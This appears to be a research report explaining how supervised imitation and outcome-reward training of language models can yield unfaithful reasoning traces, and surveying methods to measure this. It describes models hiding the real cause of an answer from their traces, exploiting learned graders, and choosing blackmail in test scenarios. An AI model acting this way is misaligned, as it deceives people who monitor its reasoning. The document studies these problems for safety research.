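# Teacher forcing and outcome reinforcement as sources of unfaithful reasoning traces

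## How do the two ways of training a model to reason work, and what is an unfaithful trace?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and draws the next token from those probabilities. Developers now train many models to write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, because models that do so score better on mathematics, programming and similar problems. The text of those steps is the model's trace, also known as its chain of thought. People read traces to check an answer, to find where a solution went wrong, or to monitor a model for unwanted behaviour. These uses depend on the written steps reflecting how the model reached its answer, and a trace is unfaithful when they do not.

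In this report, "trace" means only the raw tokens that come before the answer, not the tidied summary that some products show users instead. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to the phrase "reasoning trace" because it implies that the model uses the text as a person uses scratch work. They prefer "derivational trace". This report uses "trace" without implying any theory of how the model thinks.

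Write q for the question, t for the trace and y for the answer. The model generates the trace first and the answer second, so the probability of the two together splits into two factors:

$$p(t, y \mid q) = p(t \mid q)\; p(y \mid q, t)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes particular steps, t. The second is the probability of each possible answer given both the question and t. This factorization is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any model. It doesn't determine how much the answer depends on t. Because the model can still use the question when it writes its answer, the answer may depend on the steps heavily, slightly or not at all.

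The rest of this section uses one example problem, (3 + 4) × 5 − 6. A correct trace has three steps (3 + 4 = 7, 7 × 5 = 35 and 35 − 6 = 29) and gives the answer 29.

### Teacher forcing

Suppose a developer has a stock of worked solutions like that one. Teacher forcing trains the model to predict each token of a solution while showing it the true tokens that came before. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the tokens of one solution, trace and answer together, and let θ stand for the model's adjustable parameters. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

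$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(s_i \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

averaged over all the solutions in the data. A token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing, and the cost climbs as the probability falls. With invented probabilities, and counting only the four result tokens, the arithmetic problem might come out like this:

| Text the model sees | True next token | Model's probability for it | Cost |
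|---|---|---|---|
| question, 3 + 4 = | 7 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| … 7, 7 × 5 = | 35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| … 35, 35 − 6 = | 29 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| … 29, Answer: | 29 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Training computes a loss at every step, and the final answer counts as just one more token. Most of the training signal here comes from the multiplication. The model may have given 32 the highest probability at that point, but during training it never has to continue from 32, because the next row already contains the correct 35. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as resetting the input to the ground truth however wrong the prediction was. There is no such reset when the model is in use, and this mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

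The "true" tokens are simply the ones in the data, and they may not be correct. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on the family of open models of the same name, states that one phase of this training used all the generated examples without filtering for correctness. If a worked solution contains a false step, teacher forcing rewards the model for reproducing it.

Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, also uses teacher forcing. When developers later apply the same loss to chosen examples, this is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They can also choose which tokens count toward the loss. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the loss for the reasoning version of the model Mellum 2 covers only the assistant's final turn and its trace, and earlier turns serve as context.

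The worked solutions can come from people, from a search algorithm's log of its own execution, or from another language model. The third case is called distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on text from another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Ideally, the student's whole probability distribution would match the teacher's at every position. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows how ordinary SFT follows from that ideal. The divergence between teacher and student can be estimated from tokens that the teacher sampled, as log p(teacher) − log p(student). The first term doesn't depend on the student's parameters, so it can be dropped, which leaves the loss above. SFT on a teacher's traces therefore trains the student to imitate the teacher's distribution over text, and the loss has no term for the computation inside the teacher that produced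 the text.

### Outcome reinforcement

The other method needs no worked solutions, only questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes its own trace and answer, the checker looks at the answer, and training makes the whole response more or less likely according to the verdict. With a reward r of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the quantity to maximise is the expected reward:

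$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{(t,\,y) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\big[\, r(q, y) \,\big]$$

The expectation is taken over traces because the model has to sample one before it can answer, but the reward r does not depend on the trace. This is outcome reinforcement, which is often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the checking is automatic.

A bare reward of 0 or 1 says little without a standard of comparison, since a right answer to an easy question is no great achievement. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, takes its standard from the model's other attempts at the same question. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give the recipe that made the method widely known. For each question the model samples a group of G responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and response i receives the advantage

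$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage is how far a response's reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that group.

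Here are four attempts at the arithmetic problem. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation.

| Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 = 7, 7 × 5 = 35, 35 − 6 = 29 | 29 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 + 4 = 7, 7 × 5 = 35, 35 − 6 = 31 | 31 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 × 5 = 20, 20 + 3 = 23, 23 − 6 = 17 | 17 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 + 4 = 8, 8 × 5 = 40, 40 − 11 = 29 | 29 | 1 | +1 |

The second attempt has two correct steps and then a mistake, and training makes the whole attempt less likely, including the correct steps. In the fourth, two mistakes cancel out, and training makes both more likely. This happens because every token in a response shares the same advantage. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) writes the update rule as a sum over tokens, in which each token's log-probability moves in proportion to that advantage. The AI company Thinking Machines gives an arithmetic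 example in *On-Policy Distillation*. A student model that answers 21 learns that 21 was wrong, but not whether its mistake was in the order of operations or the arithmetic.

Outcome reinforcement therefore doesn't grade individual steps, but it does affect them indirectly through the final answer. Over thousands of samples, "3 + 4 = 7" will become more likely relative to "3 + 4 = 8" if responses containing it end in the right answer more often. This is enough to raise scores. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to GRPO with sixteen attempts per question, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

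The full GRPO objective restrains the trace somewhat, even though no one grades it. It limits how far one update can move any token's probability and adds a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek-AI also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its trace between the prescribed tags. For the later model R1, they added a reward for keeping to one language, measured as the share of the trace's words in the target language. These rewards depend on the form of the trace, not on whether its steps are correct. Process supervision rewards individual steps, but DeepSeek-AI declined to use learned graders for reasoning tasks because the model tended to exploit their flaws.

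### Two differences, and a third method between

The two regimes differ in whose text the model trains on and how the training scores tokens. SFT is off-policy because its text is fixed in advance and usually comes from elsewhere, while outcome reinforcement is on-policy because the model trains on what it has just written. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls SFT's supervision dense, since each token has its own target, and RLVR's sparse, since a whole response shares one reward.

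These two properties can come apart. In on-policy distillation the student writes the response and a teacher model then scores every token of it.

| Method | Who wrote the text | What the score rests on |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, including distillation | a person, a program or another model | each token, against the data |
| Outcome reinforcement | the model itself | the final answer |
| On-policy distillation | the model itself | each token, against a teacher's probabilities |

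A developer can also run SFT on the model's own responses after discarding those with wrong answers. This method falls between the first two rows.

A study that compares SFT with outcome reinforcement changes the source of the text, the density of the scoring, the objective and usually the optimiser settings together. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) varied who wrote the text while holding the rest of a distillation set-up fixed. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's own (on-policy) text and 73% with the teacher's. Forgetting of older skills depended on the learning rate, not on off-policy data as earlier work had claimed. Whoever wrote the text, scores on unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. On-policy text did help on harder variants of one arithmetic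 task. The study did not measure faithfulness, but its results are a reason not to assume that any gap between SFT and outcome reinforcement comes from on-policy training itself.

### Three things "unfaithful" can mean

Researchers use the one word for three different failures, and a training method may cause one of them without the others.

In the first case, called bypass, the answer does not causally depend on the steps. Suppose the model writes out 7, 35, 29 and answers 29. Someone replaces the steps with 9, 45, 39, and the model still answers 29, because it was computing the answer from the question or recalling it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case as conditional independence, where the answer y is independent of the trace t given the question q. In the factorisation above, p(y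 | q, t) then has the same value for every t.

A trace can also be wrong when the answer is right. In the fourth attempt in the table of samples, the trace contains the error 3 + 4 = 8, which a stray 11 then cancels. This trace lacks validity, the correctness of the steps by the rules of the task. Kambhampati and colleagues note that training on verified answers brings "no guarantees of trace correctness". Validity does not imply that the answer depends on the trace, or the reverse. In the bypass example, every step was correct but the answer did not depend on them. The trace with the cancelling errors may well have produced its answer, since 40 − 11 is 29.

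A trace can also be unfaithful by omission. For example, a weaker model might usually get the last subtraction wrong and answer 31. If its prompt includes a leaked answer key with the answer 29, it writes three correct steps, answers 29 and never mentions the key. Every step is valid, and the answer may even depend on the steps, because the key can act through the first factor, p(t | q), by changing which steps the model writes. But a reader would still be wrong about why the model answered 29. The trace lacks verbalisation, which means stating a factor known to have changed the answer.

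Yu and colleagues draw a related distinction between steps that causally affect the answer and steps that an outsider can verify. An answer might depend entirely on a trace too vague for anyone else to follow. Such a trace doesn't necessarily hide any outside influence, so it fits none of the three senses neatly, though it is closest to the third.

Researchers test each sense of faithfulness differently. They test dependence by altering the trace, validity by checking the trace against the rules of the task, and verbalisation by planting an influence and checking whether the trace mentions it. A claim that a training method "improves faithfulness" means little unless the reader knows which of these tests the researchers ran.

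### Most models get both kinds of training

Few reasoning models are trained by imitation alone or reinforcement alone, so it is hard to compare the two methods by comparing models. R1 had SFT on thousands of example traces, then reinforcement, then more SFT on filtered samples, then a second round of reinforcement. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes R1's successor, for which specialist models each went through fine-tuning and then GRPO before on-policy distillation merged them into one. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same process. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts on-policy distillation between SFT and reinforcement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but its short account of training does not mention whether they also imitate traces.

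Even the apparent exceptions mix the two kinds of training. R1-Zero had no SFT stage, but DeepSeek-AI acknowledge that its pre-training text included many reasoning traces, some of them in answers written by OpenAI's models. Two of the K2-Horizon models had SFT and no reinforcement stage, but much of their SFT data came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model distilled from specialists trained with GRPO. A student model can therefore pick up any effects that outcome reinforcement had on how earlier models write their steps, even if it has no reinforcement stage itself.

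The effect of a training stage also depends on the stages before it. Acikgoz and colleagues prepared a small student model in one of two ways before on-policy distillation from the same teacher. After a short round of SFT, the student reached 35.4% accuracy under distillation. After outcome reinforcement, it started higher, at 38.5%, but distillation lowered its accuracy to 28.4%. These figures measure only accuracy, but there is no obvious reason why the link between steps and answers should be less sensitive to earlier training. Finding out what each stage contributed to that link in a finished model therefore requires measurements before and after the stage.

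## How can one test whether an answer depends on the stated steps?

A model can write the same trace whether or not it uses it, so reading the trace cannot show whether the answer depended on it. Researchers instead change the trace or the prompt and check whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed the basic edits: cut the trace short, insert a mistake, reword it, or replace it with rows of dots. Many later tests build on these edits, which require researchers to insert text into the model's trace. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that the interfaces of proprietary frontier models don't allow this, so much of the evidence comes from open models.

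### Cutting the trace short

Suppose a researcher stops the trace early and makes the model answer at once. If the model already gives its eventual answer, the remaining steps weren't needed to reach it. Yu and colleagues turned this idea into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Take a trace of T tokens that led to the answer y. Let $p_k$ be the probability of y when the model has the question and only the first k tokens of the trace, and let $p_T$ be the probability after the whole trace. Then

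$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Bernoulli(p) is a two-way split, with probability p for the answer y and 1 − p for anything else. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are by comparing each with their average, M:

$$\text{JS}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum P \log_2\frac{P}{M} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum Q \log_2\frac{Q}{M}$$

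With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no outcome in common.

Suppose the probability of the final answer y is 0.2 throughout the first half of a trace and 0.95 throughout the second. In the first half, the average of the two distributions gives y a probability of 0.575, and the two sums come to 0.43 and 0.53, so the divergence is 0.48 bits. In the second half, the divergence is zero. Averaged over the whole trace, CIR is about 0.24 bits. If the probability were 0.95 from the start, CIR would be zero, because the answer would be as probable before the first step as after the last.

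The averaging can lower CIR even when the answer came from the trace just as much as before. If a model worked out its answer in the first tenth of a trace and spent the rest checking it, CIR would be only 0.05 bits with the same two probabilities.

Truncation removes steps but never adds false ones, and a model that can answer without its steps may still follow a wrong one. Yu and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they interpret a CIR of zero to mean that the answer is independent of the trace. Lanham and colleagues tested both truncation and inserted mistakes on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. To test mistakes, they inserted a mistaken sentence and let the model continue from there. On their scale, 0 means that the answer never changed. Inserted mistakes scored higher than truncation on all eight sets, from 0.07 against 0.02 on the easiest to 0.52 against 0.44 on the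 hardest.

### Replacing the steps

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, replace the steps with corrupted ones and measure the loss of accuracy. Their basic quantity is the average treatment effect,

$$\text{ATE} = E(Y \mid do(X)) - E(Y)$$

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and do(X) means that the researchers set the steps X themselves instead of letting the model write them. A model that starts at 70% accuracy has less to lose than one that starts at 90%, so they divide the size of the effect by the largest effect possible. The result is the relative average treatment effect, or R-ATE.

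The replacement steps come from the model's own text. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, an earlier version of the same work, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the numbers in mathematical steps with random digits and negated the last third of the assertions in logic problems.

DeepSeek-R1 writes a long stretch of thinking, then a short worked solution, then the answer. Fu and colleagues intervene on the thinking and the solution separately. On three-digit multiplication, the model's accuracy was 0.99. With a random written solution, it fell to 0.652, a loss of 0.338, or 34.1% of the original accuracy. With random thinking, it was 0.988.

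Fu and colleagues randomised the thinking but left the written solution unchanged, so the last figure measures only the direct influence of the thinking on the answer. The thinking could still affect the answer by shaping the solution, and this experiment would miss that effect.

A third intervention keeps the steps fixed and adds a misleading remark to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Fu and colleagues combine the results into four causal structures. The table gives an example of each, with accuracy under normal conditions and after each intervention. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems.

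| Structure | What affects the answer | Example | Normal | Random steps | Misleading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | steps only | GPT-4, multiplication | 0.816 | 0.040 | 0.848 |
| Common cause | prompt wording only | GPT-4, addition | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.826 |
| Full connection | both | DeepSeek-R1, addition | 0.996 | 0.278 | 0.978 |
| Isolation | neither | GPT-4, GSM8K | 0.946 | 0.932 | 0.946 |

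Fu and colleagues treat the chain as the ideal. Under a common cause, the prompt drives both the steps and the answer, and the steps explain the answer after the fact. In isolation, the answer follows from the question itself, as if the model had memorised it. In both cases, the answer bypasses the steps. GPT-4 shows three of the four structures across three kinds of problem, so the structure depends on the task as well as the model.

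The labels are less precise than the effect sizes behind them. Fu and colleagues count an effect as present if it is statistically significant at the 1% level in McNemar's test, which is based on the questions where an intervention changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. DeepSeek-R1 misses the ideal label on addition because a misleading prompt lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. Yet random steps reduced its accuracy there by 72.1%, twice the effect on multiplication, where it gets the label. The labels also depend on sample size. A 7.1% effect for GPT-4 on 204 logic questions was not significant, while an 8.3% effect for DeepSeek-R1 on 600 logic questions was. The size of an effect depends on how badly the edit damages the text, so Fu and colleagues warn against comparing R-ATE across different kinds of intervention.

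### Giving the trace to another reader

To detect steps that drive the answer but that nobody else could follow, Yu and colleagues pair CIR with a second score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). They delete the final answer wherever it appears in the trace, which leaves a cleaned trace t′. A second model, the verifier, then follows t′ to an answer twice, once with the question in view and once without it:

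$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[\,v(q, t') = v(t')\,\big]$$

Here v is the answer that the verifier reaches from the text in brackets. SR is 1 if the verifier's two answers agree and 0 if they differ.

In the arithmetic problem from the previous section, (3 + 4) × 5 − 6, the cleaned trace ends at "35 − 6 =". The verifier can complete that line without the question, so SR is 1. If the trace had only listed the operations in order (bracket, multiply, subtract), a verifier without the question would have no numbers to work with, and SR would probably be 0.

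CIR measures whether the answer still depends on the trace once the question is known. SR measures whether the answer still depends on the question once the trace is known, so a high SR is not evidence that the first model used its own steps.

Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a capable verifier can fill in missing steps. A trace could also score well by copying the question, so they use a stricter version, SR−, which removes paraphrases of the question as well. Scores from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini correlated at 0.97, so the choice of verifier seems to matter little, at least between similar models.

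### Planting a cue

A researcher can't check whether a trace mentions an influence without knowing what the influence was, so tests of verbalisation usually plant one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, give the procedure for multiple-choice questions. The model first answers the plain question. The researchers then pick a different option, a, and add a cue h that points to it, for example "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" a. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to a, and look for the cue in the new trace $t_h$:

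$$\text{verbalisation rate} = \frac{\#\{\,y_h = a \text{ and } t_h \text{ states the cue}\,\}}{\#\{\,y_h = a\,\}}$$

Here $y_h$ is the answer to the question with the cue. Other cues are less obvious, such as a metadata field that contains the answer, or black squares that mark the right option in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question.

The result depends heavily on what counts as stating the cue. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) requires the trace to acknowledge that the cue decided or changed the answer, so a trace that mentions the professor but gives other reasons fails. Another language model usually makes this judgement, and it can be unreliable. The one Zaman and Srivastava used agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the traces it marked as verbalising the cue did so, and it found only 31% of the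 traces that did. Because verbalisation was rare, the model could match most of the labels by marking every trace as not verbalising. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their main comparisons on traces without any of the cue's words, and the conclusions held.

In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers came with a trace that didn't state the cue. They argue that some of this is incompleteness, since a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. When they sampled many traces per question, the chance that at least one in sixteen mentioned the professor rose to nearly 0.9 for one model. Even so, someone who reads a single trace may usually miss the cue. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of sixteen would do so 89% of the time. For the metadata and black-square cues, extra samples hardly raised this chance in the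 small models.

Cue tests also miss omissions that researchers didn't think to provoke. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports traces that conceal systematic biases on naturally worded questions without planted cues.

### Checking the steps themselves

Validity is the easiest of the three senses of faithfulness to test when the task has exact rules, because the researcher doesn't need to intervene on the model. Bao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to convert the steps of addition and multiplication problems into equations, then compared these with those of a correct solution. For word problems and logic, two of the researchers read 200 traces per task and looked for fallacies and factual errors, with 96% agreement on the 100 they both read.

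Comparing a solution with a single reference may be too strict. Someone could solve the arithmetic problem as 15 + 20 − 6, which is valid but shares few equations with the standard solution. A program that only checks whether each equation is true would accept this answer, but it would also accept a list of true equations unrelated to the problem. A good checker must verify that each step is true and that it follows from the question or from earlier steps.

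Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, improve the test of dependence by using problems with exact rules, built as small networks of arithmetic or logical operations. After each edit to a step, a program recomputes the answer that should follow. For example, if the first step of the arithmetic problem became 3 + 4 = 9, a model that follows its steps should answer 39. An answer of 17 would show that the edit had disturbed the model, but not that the model had reasoned from it. They also make placebo edits, which change the text but not its meaning, and so should not change the answer.

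### When the model can answer without a trace

If a model can get the answer from the question alone, removing the steps will change little, regardless of its training. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this closely. On ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, their model was right 96% of the time without a trace, and the truncation score was 0.02. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the figures were 28% and 0.44. The other six sets fall between these two, and the score drops almost steadily as accuracy without a trace rises.

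Lanham and colleagues also used a cheaper measure of unfaithfulness: the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. By this measure, the models in one company's family became less faithful as they grew beyond 13 billion parameters. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the study on three families of open models. They noticed that weak models often gave the same answer twice simply because they favoured one letter. To correct for this, they divided the measure by how often a model picks the same letter after the options have changed places:

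$$U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{share of answers that are the same with and without a trace}}{\text{share of letters that are the same after shuffling, without a trace}}$$

Before the correction, the measure was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (R² = 0.025). Afterwards the correlation was strong (R² = 0.74), and more accurate models appeared less faithful. Bentham and colleagues doubt that one can learn much about faithfulness from a measure so strongly correlated with accuracy.

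A low dependence score can be correct despite their objection, since a model that knows its grade-school science may not need the steps. But the score is a bad basis for comparing training methods, because a method that improves a model's unaided answers will lower measured dependence even if the model uses its steps as before on the problems where it needs them. A fair comparison should use problems that neither model can solve without a trace, or at least include accuracy without a trace next to the score. Yu and colleagues ran a control of this kind by training a second copy of their model to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the copy did about as well as the original.

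Low dependence also doesn't show whether the trace describes what happens inside the model. Bentham and colleagues hypothesize that capable models store the information from the steps in their weights. Using a method by Tutek and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava trained models to forget one written step, then asked the question again without a trace. If the answer changes, the model was probably relying on the same knowledge that the step expressed. For Llama-3.2-3B, they found such a step in at least half of the traces that failed to mention a cue and whose removal left the answer unchanged.

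Scoring only the questions that a model got right can also distort results. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right and responds properly to edits on 90% of those, but on only 60% of the ones it got wrong. Its rate across all questions is 84%, but the filtered rate is 90%. Pan and Pan show that this gap equals the covariance between responding properly and answering correctly, divided by accuracy. For the model GLM-5.3, the gap was 7.4 percentage points. Two training methods that produce different accuracies would therefore have different gaps, and the filter could account for part of any apparent difference in faithfulness.

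The filter also discards many unfaithful traces. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic measures with human labels and found that 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful had wrong answers. Among traces with wrong answers, no metric of this family was detectably better than chance at identifying the unfaithful ones. The labels are human judgements rather than measurements of the model's computation, but the result is a reason to trust these metrics more for averages over many questions than for judging a single trace.

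### An edited trace is not the model's own text

A model that has just read a sentence it would never have written may ignore it, correct it or become confused. If the model ignores or corrects the sentence, the test understates how much it normally depends on its steps. If it becomes confused, the test may overstate this dependence. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters in fictional scenarios where a model can choose to blackmail someone or blow the whistle. The researchers inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern, which were handwritten or came from other models or from the same model in a different context. All three kinds had effects close to zero. The researchers also had the model continue its trace many times from the same point and kept continuations that happened to express the target thought. These on-policy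 edits had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing completely.

Those cases involved decisions rather than calculations, and a wrong digit in a multiplication may be harder for a model to ignore than a stray moral reflection. Still, if a handwritten edit to a step has almost no effect on the answer, that is weak evidence that the model bypasses the step. Deleting a step has a related problem, because the model may write the same idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues handle this by resampling until the idea stays out of the rest of the trace.

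Napa and colleagues gave four open reasoning models traces, half of them altered, and warned the models about possible alterations. The models detected the changes only modestly better than chance. Even when the entire second half of a trace was missing, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than guessing. This makes it less likely that models recognise such tests and deliberately adjust their behaviour. The problem that Macar and colleagues found remains, because a model can give a foreign sentence little weight without being able to report that it is foreign.

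### Influence and verbalisation come apart

It is tempting to assume that a trace which conceals the real reason for an answer must be decoration. If a cue had fixed the answer in advance, the model should be confident in that answer before it writes a single step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by plotting confidence curves. For a trace with steps $r_1, \dots, r_N$ and final answer A, they computed

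$$c_i = p(A \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_i)$$

for every i from 0 to N. These are much the same probabilities that go into CIR, but the curve also shows when the answer became likely. They restricted the analysis to questions where a cue had changed the model's answer, and separated traces that acknowledged the cue from traces that didn't.

The expectation failed in both directions. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on common-sense questions, confidence in the cued answer climbed over the course of traces that never acknowledged the cue. The steps were guiding the model to the answer while hiding why they led there. QwQ-32B, on graduate-level science questions, did the opposite. Its traces acknowledged the cue, but confidence was high from the start and stayed roughly flat. The explanation was honest and had little effect. (The first model learned by distillation and the second by reinforcement, a contrast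 for the later sections on direct comparisons.)

Zaman and Srivastava separated the two routes by which a cue can act. Let $p_a$ be the probability of the cued option, q and t the plain question and its trace, and $q_h$ and $t_h$ the question with the cue and the trace that the model writes for it:

$$\text{direct effect} = E\big[p_a(q_h, t) - p_a(q, t)\big]$$
$$\text{indirect effect} = E\big[p_a(q, t_h) - p_a(q, t)\big]$$

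To measure the direct effect, researchers add the cue but keep the trace written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the cue but keep the trace it produced. With the professor cue, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for the metadata cue, which gives the answer away, while the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares.

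Macar and colleagues tested how a cue affects the answer indirectly, through the sentences of the trace. They collected 40 traces, each from a different question, in which a distilled 14-billion-parameter model had followed a cue without mentioning it. They then transplanted longer and longer openings of these traces into a prompt without the cue. The more of the trace they transplanted, the more often the model gave the cued answer, and the rise was usually gradual. No single sentence contained an obvious error that the model would have caught. The cue had biased many small choices, including whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written under a cue.

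Several groups now train models directly on scores from tests like these. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that gains on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to others.

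## What does imitation-learning theory predict about a model that copies reasoning?

Imitation learning is the study of how to learn a task from an expert's demonstrations, without any reward. Its classic applications are self-driving vehicles and helicopters, but teacher forcing on worked traces also fits this definition. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the worked solutions are the demonstrations. Researchers call this kind of training behaviour cloning, and their theorems about it apply to reasoning traces if the assumptions hold there. The theorems limit how much worse the learner performs than the expert, but they don't address the causal dependence that the tests in the previous section measure.

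### Exposure bias and compounding error

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described a problem with training a network on true text when it must later continue from its own output. One wrong word can lead to a state that did not occur in training, where the network is likely to make more mistakes. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "exposure bias" for this mismatch between training and generation.

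In the arithmetic problem (3 + 4) × 5 − 6, the line 7 × 5 = 32 would lead to such a state. The model still assigns a probability to every possible next token, but training never computed a loss on those probabilities.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had already worked out what this can cost. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step as long as it is on the expert's path, and the task has H steps. In the worst case the learner never recovers from an error. The first error comes at step t with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it spoils that step and all the later ones, H − t + 1 in total. The expected number of steps off course is therefore

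$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;=\; H - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^{H}\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

The fraction on the right is the expected number of steps completed before the first error. With an error rate of 0.01 and 50 steps, the chance of no error is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605. The fraction is then 39.1, so the expected number of steps off course is 10.9. If each error affected only one step, that number would be 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

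| Steps | Chance of no error | Expected steps off course, no recovery | If each error costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 37.2 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 401.7 | 5.0 |

While errors are rare, the sum is close to εH²/2. The loss grows with the square of the task's length because a longer task has more chances for a first error and more remaining steps that an error can cause the learner to lose. Going from 10 steps to 50 multiplies the loss by about 20. The growth slows later only because the learner cannot lose more than H steps.

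An error doesn't need to confuse the learner to have this effect. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor with error rate ε on correct input makes an expected

$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

mistakes when it runs on its own output. For the same 1% and 50 steps, that is 9.4. The formula describes a chain of two-valued outputs in which each output is computed from the last, so one error makes everything after it wrong until a second error happens to cancel it. Most of the wrong outputs in such a chain follow correctly from a wrong predecessor. The errors spread because the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

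### DAgger, and the trouble with asking for corrections

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It begins with ordinary behaviour cloning. The learner then performs the task, and the expert labels every state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner trains on these labels together with the original demonstrations, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds, the data contain the learner's typical mistakes and the right response to each.

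The guarantee for DAgger replaces εH² with uHε, apart from a constant. Here ε is the error rate on the states the learner itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always repair a mistake by losing two steps, the expected loss over 50 steps with a 1% error rate is about 1 step. If even the expert cannot recover, u is about as large as H and the bound again grows quadratically with H.

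A human driver can say how to steer from anywhere on the road, but Ranzato and colleagues point out that finding the best next word after an arbitrary, partly wrong opening is generally intractable. Scheduled sampling, a method from Bengio and colleagues, avoids this problem by always using the word at the same position in the reference text as the target. At each position, the network is randomly given either the true previous word or its own prediction, and the share of its own predictions rises during training. The method raised a standard score for image captions from 28.8 to 30.6 and helped win a captioning competition in 2015. A network that always saw its own predictions during training scored 11.2.

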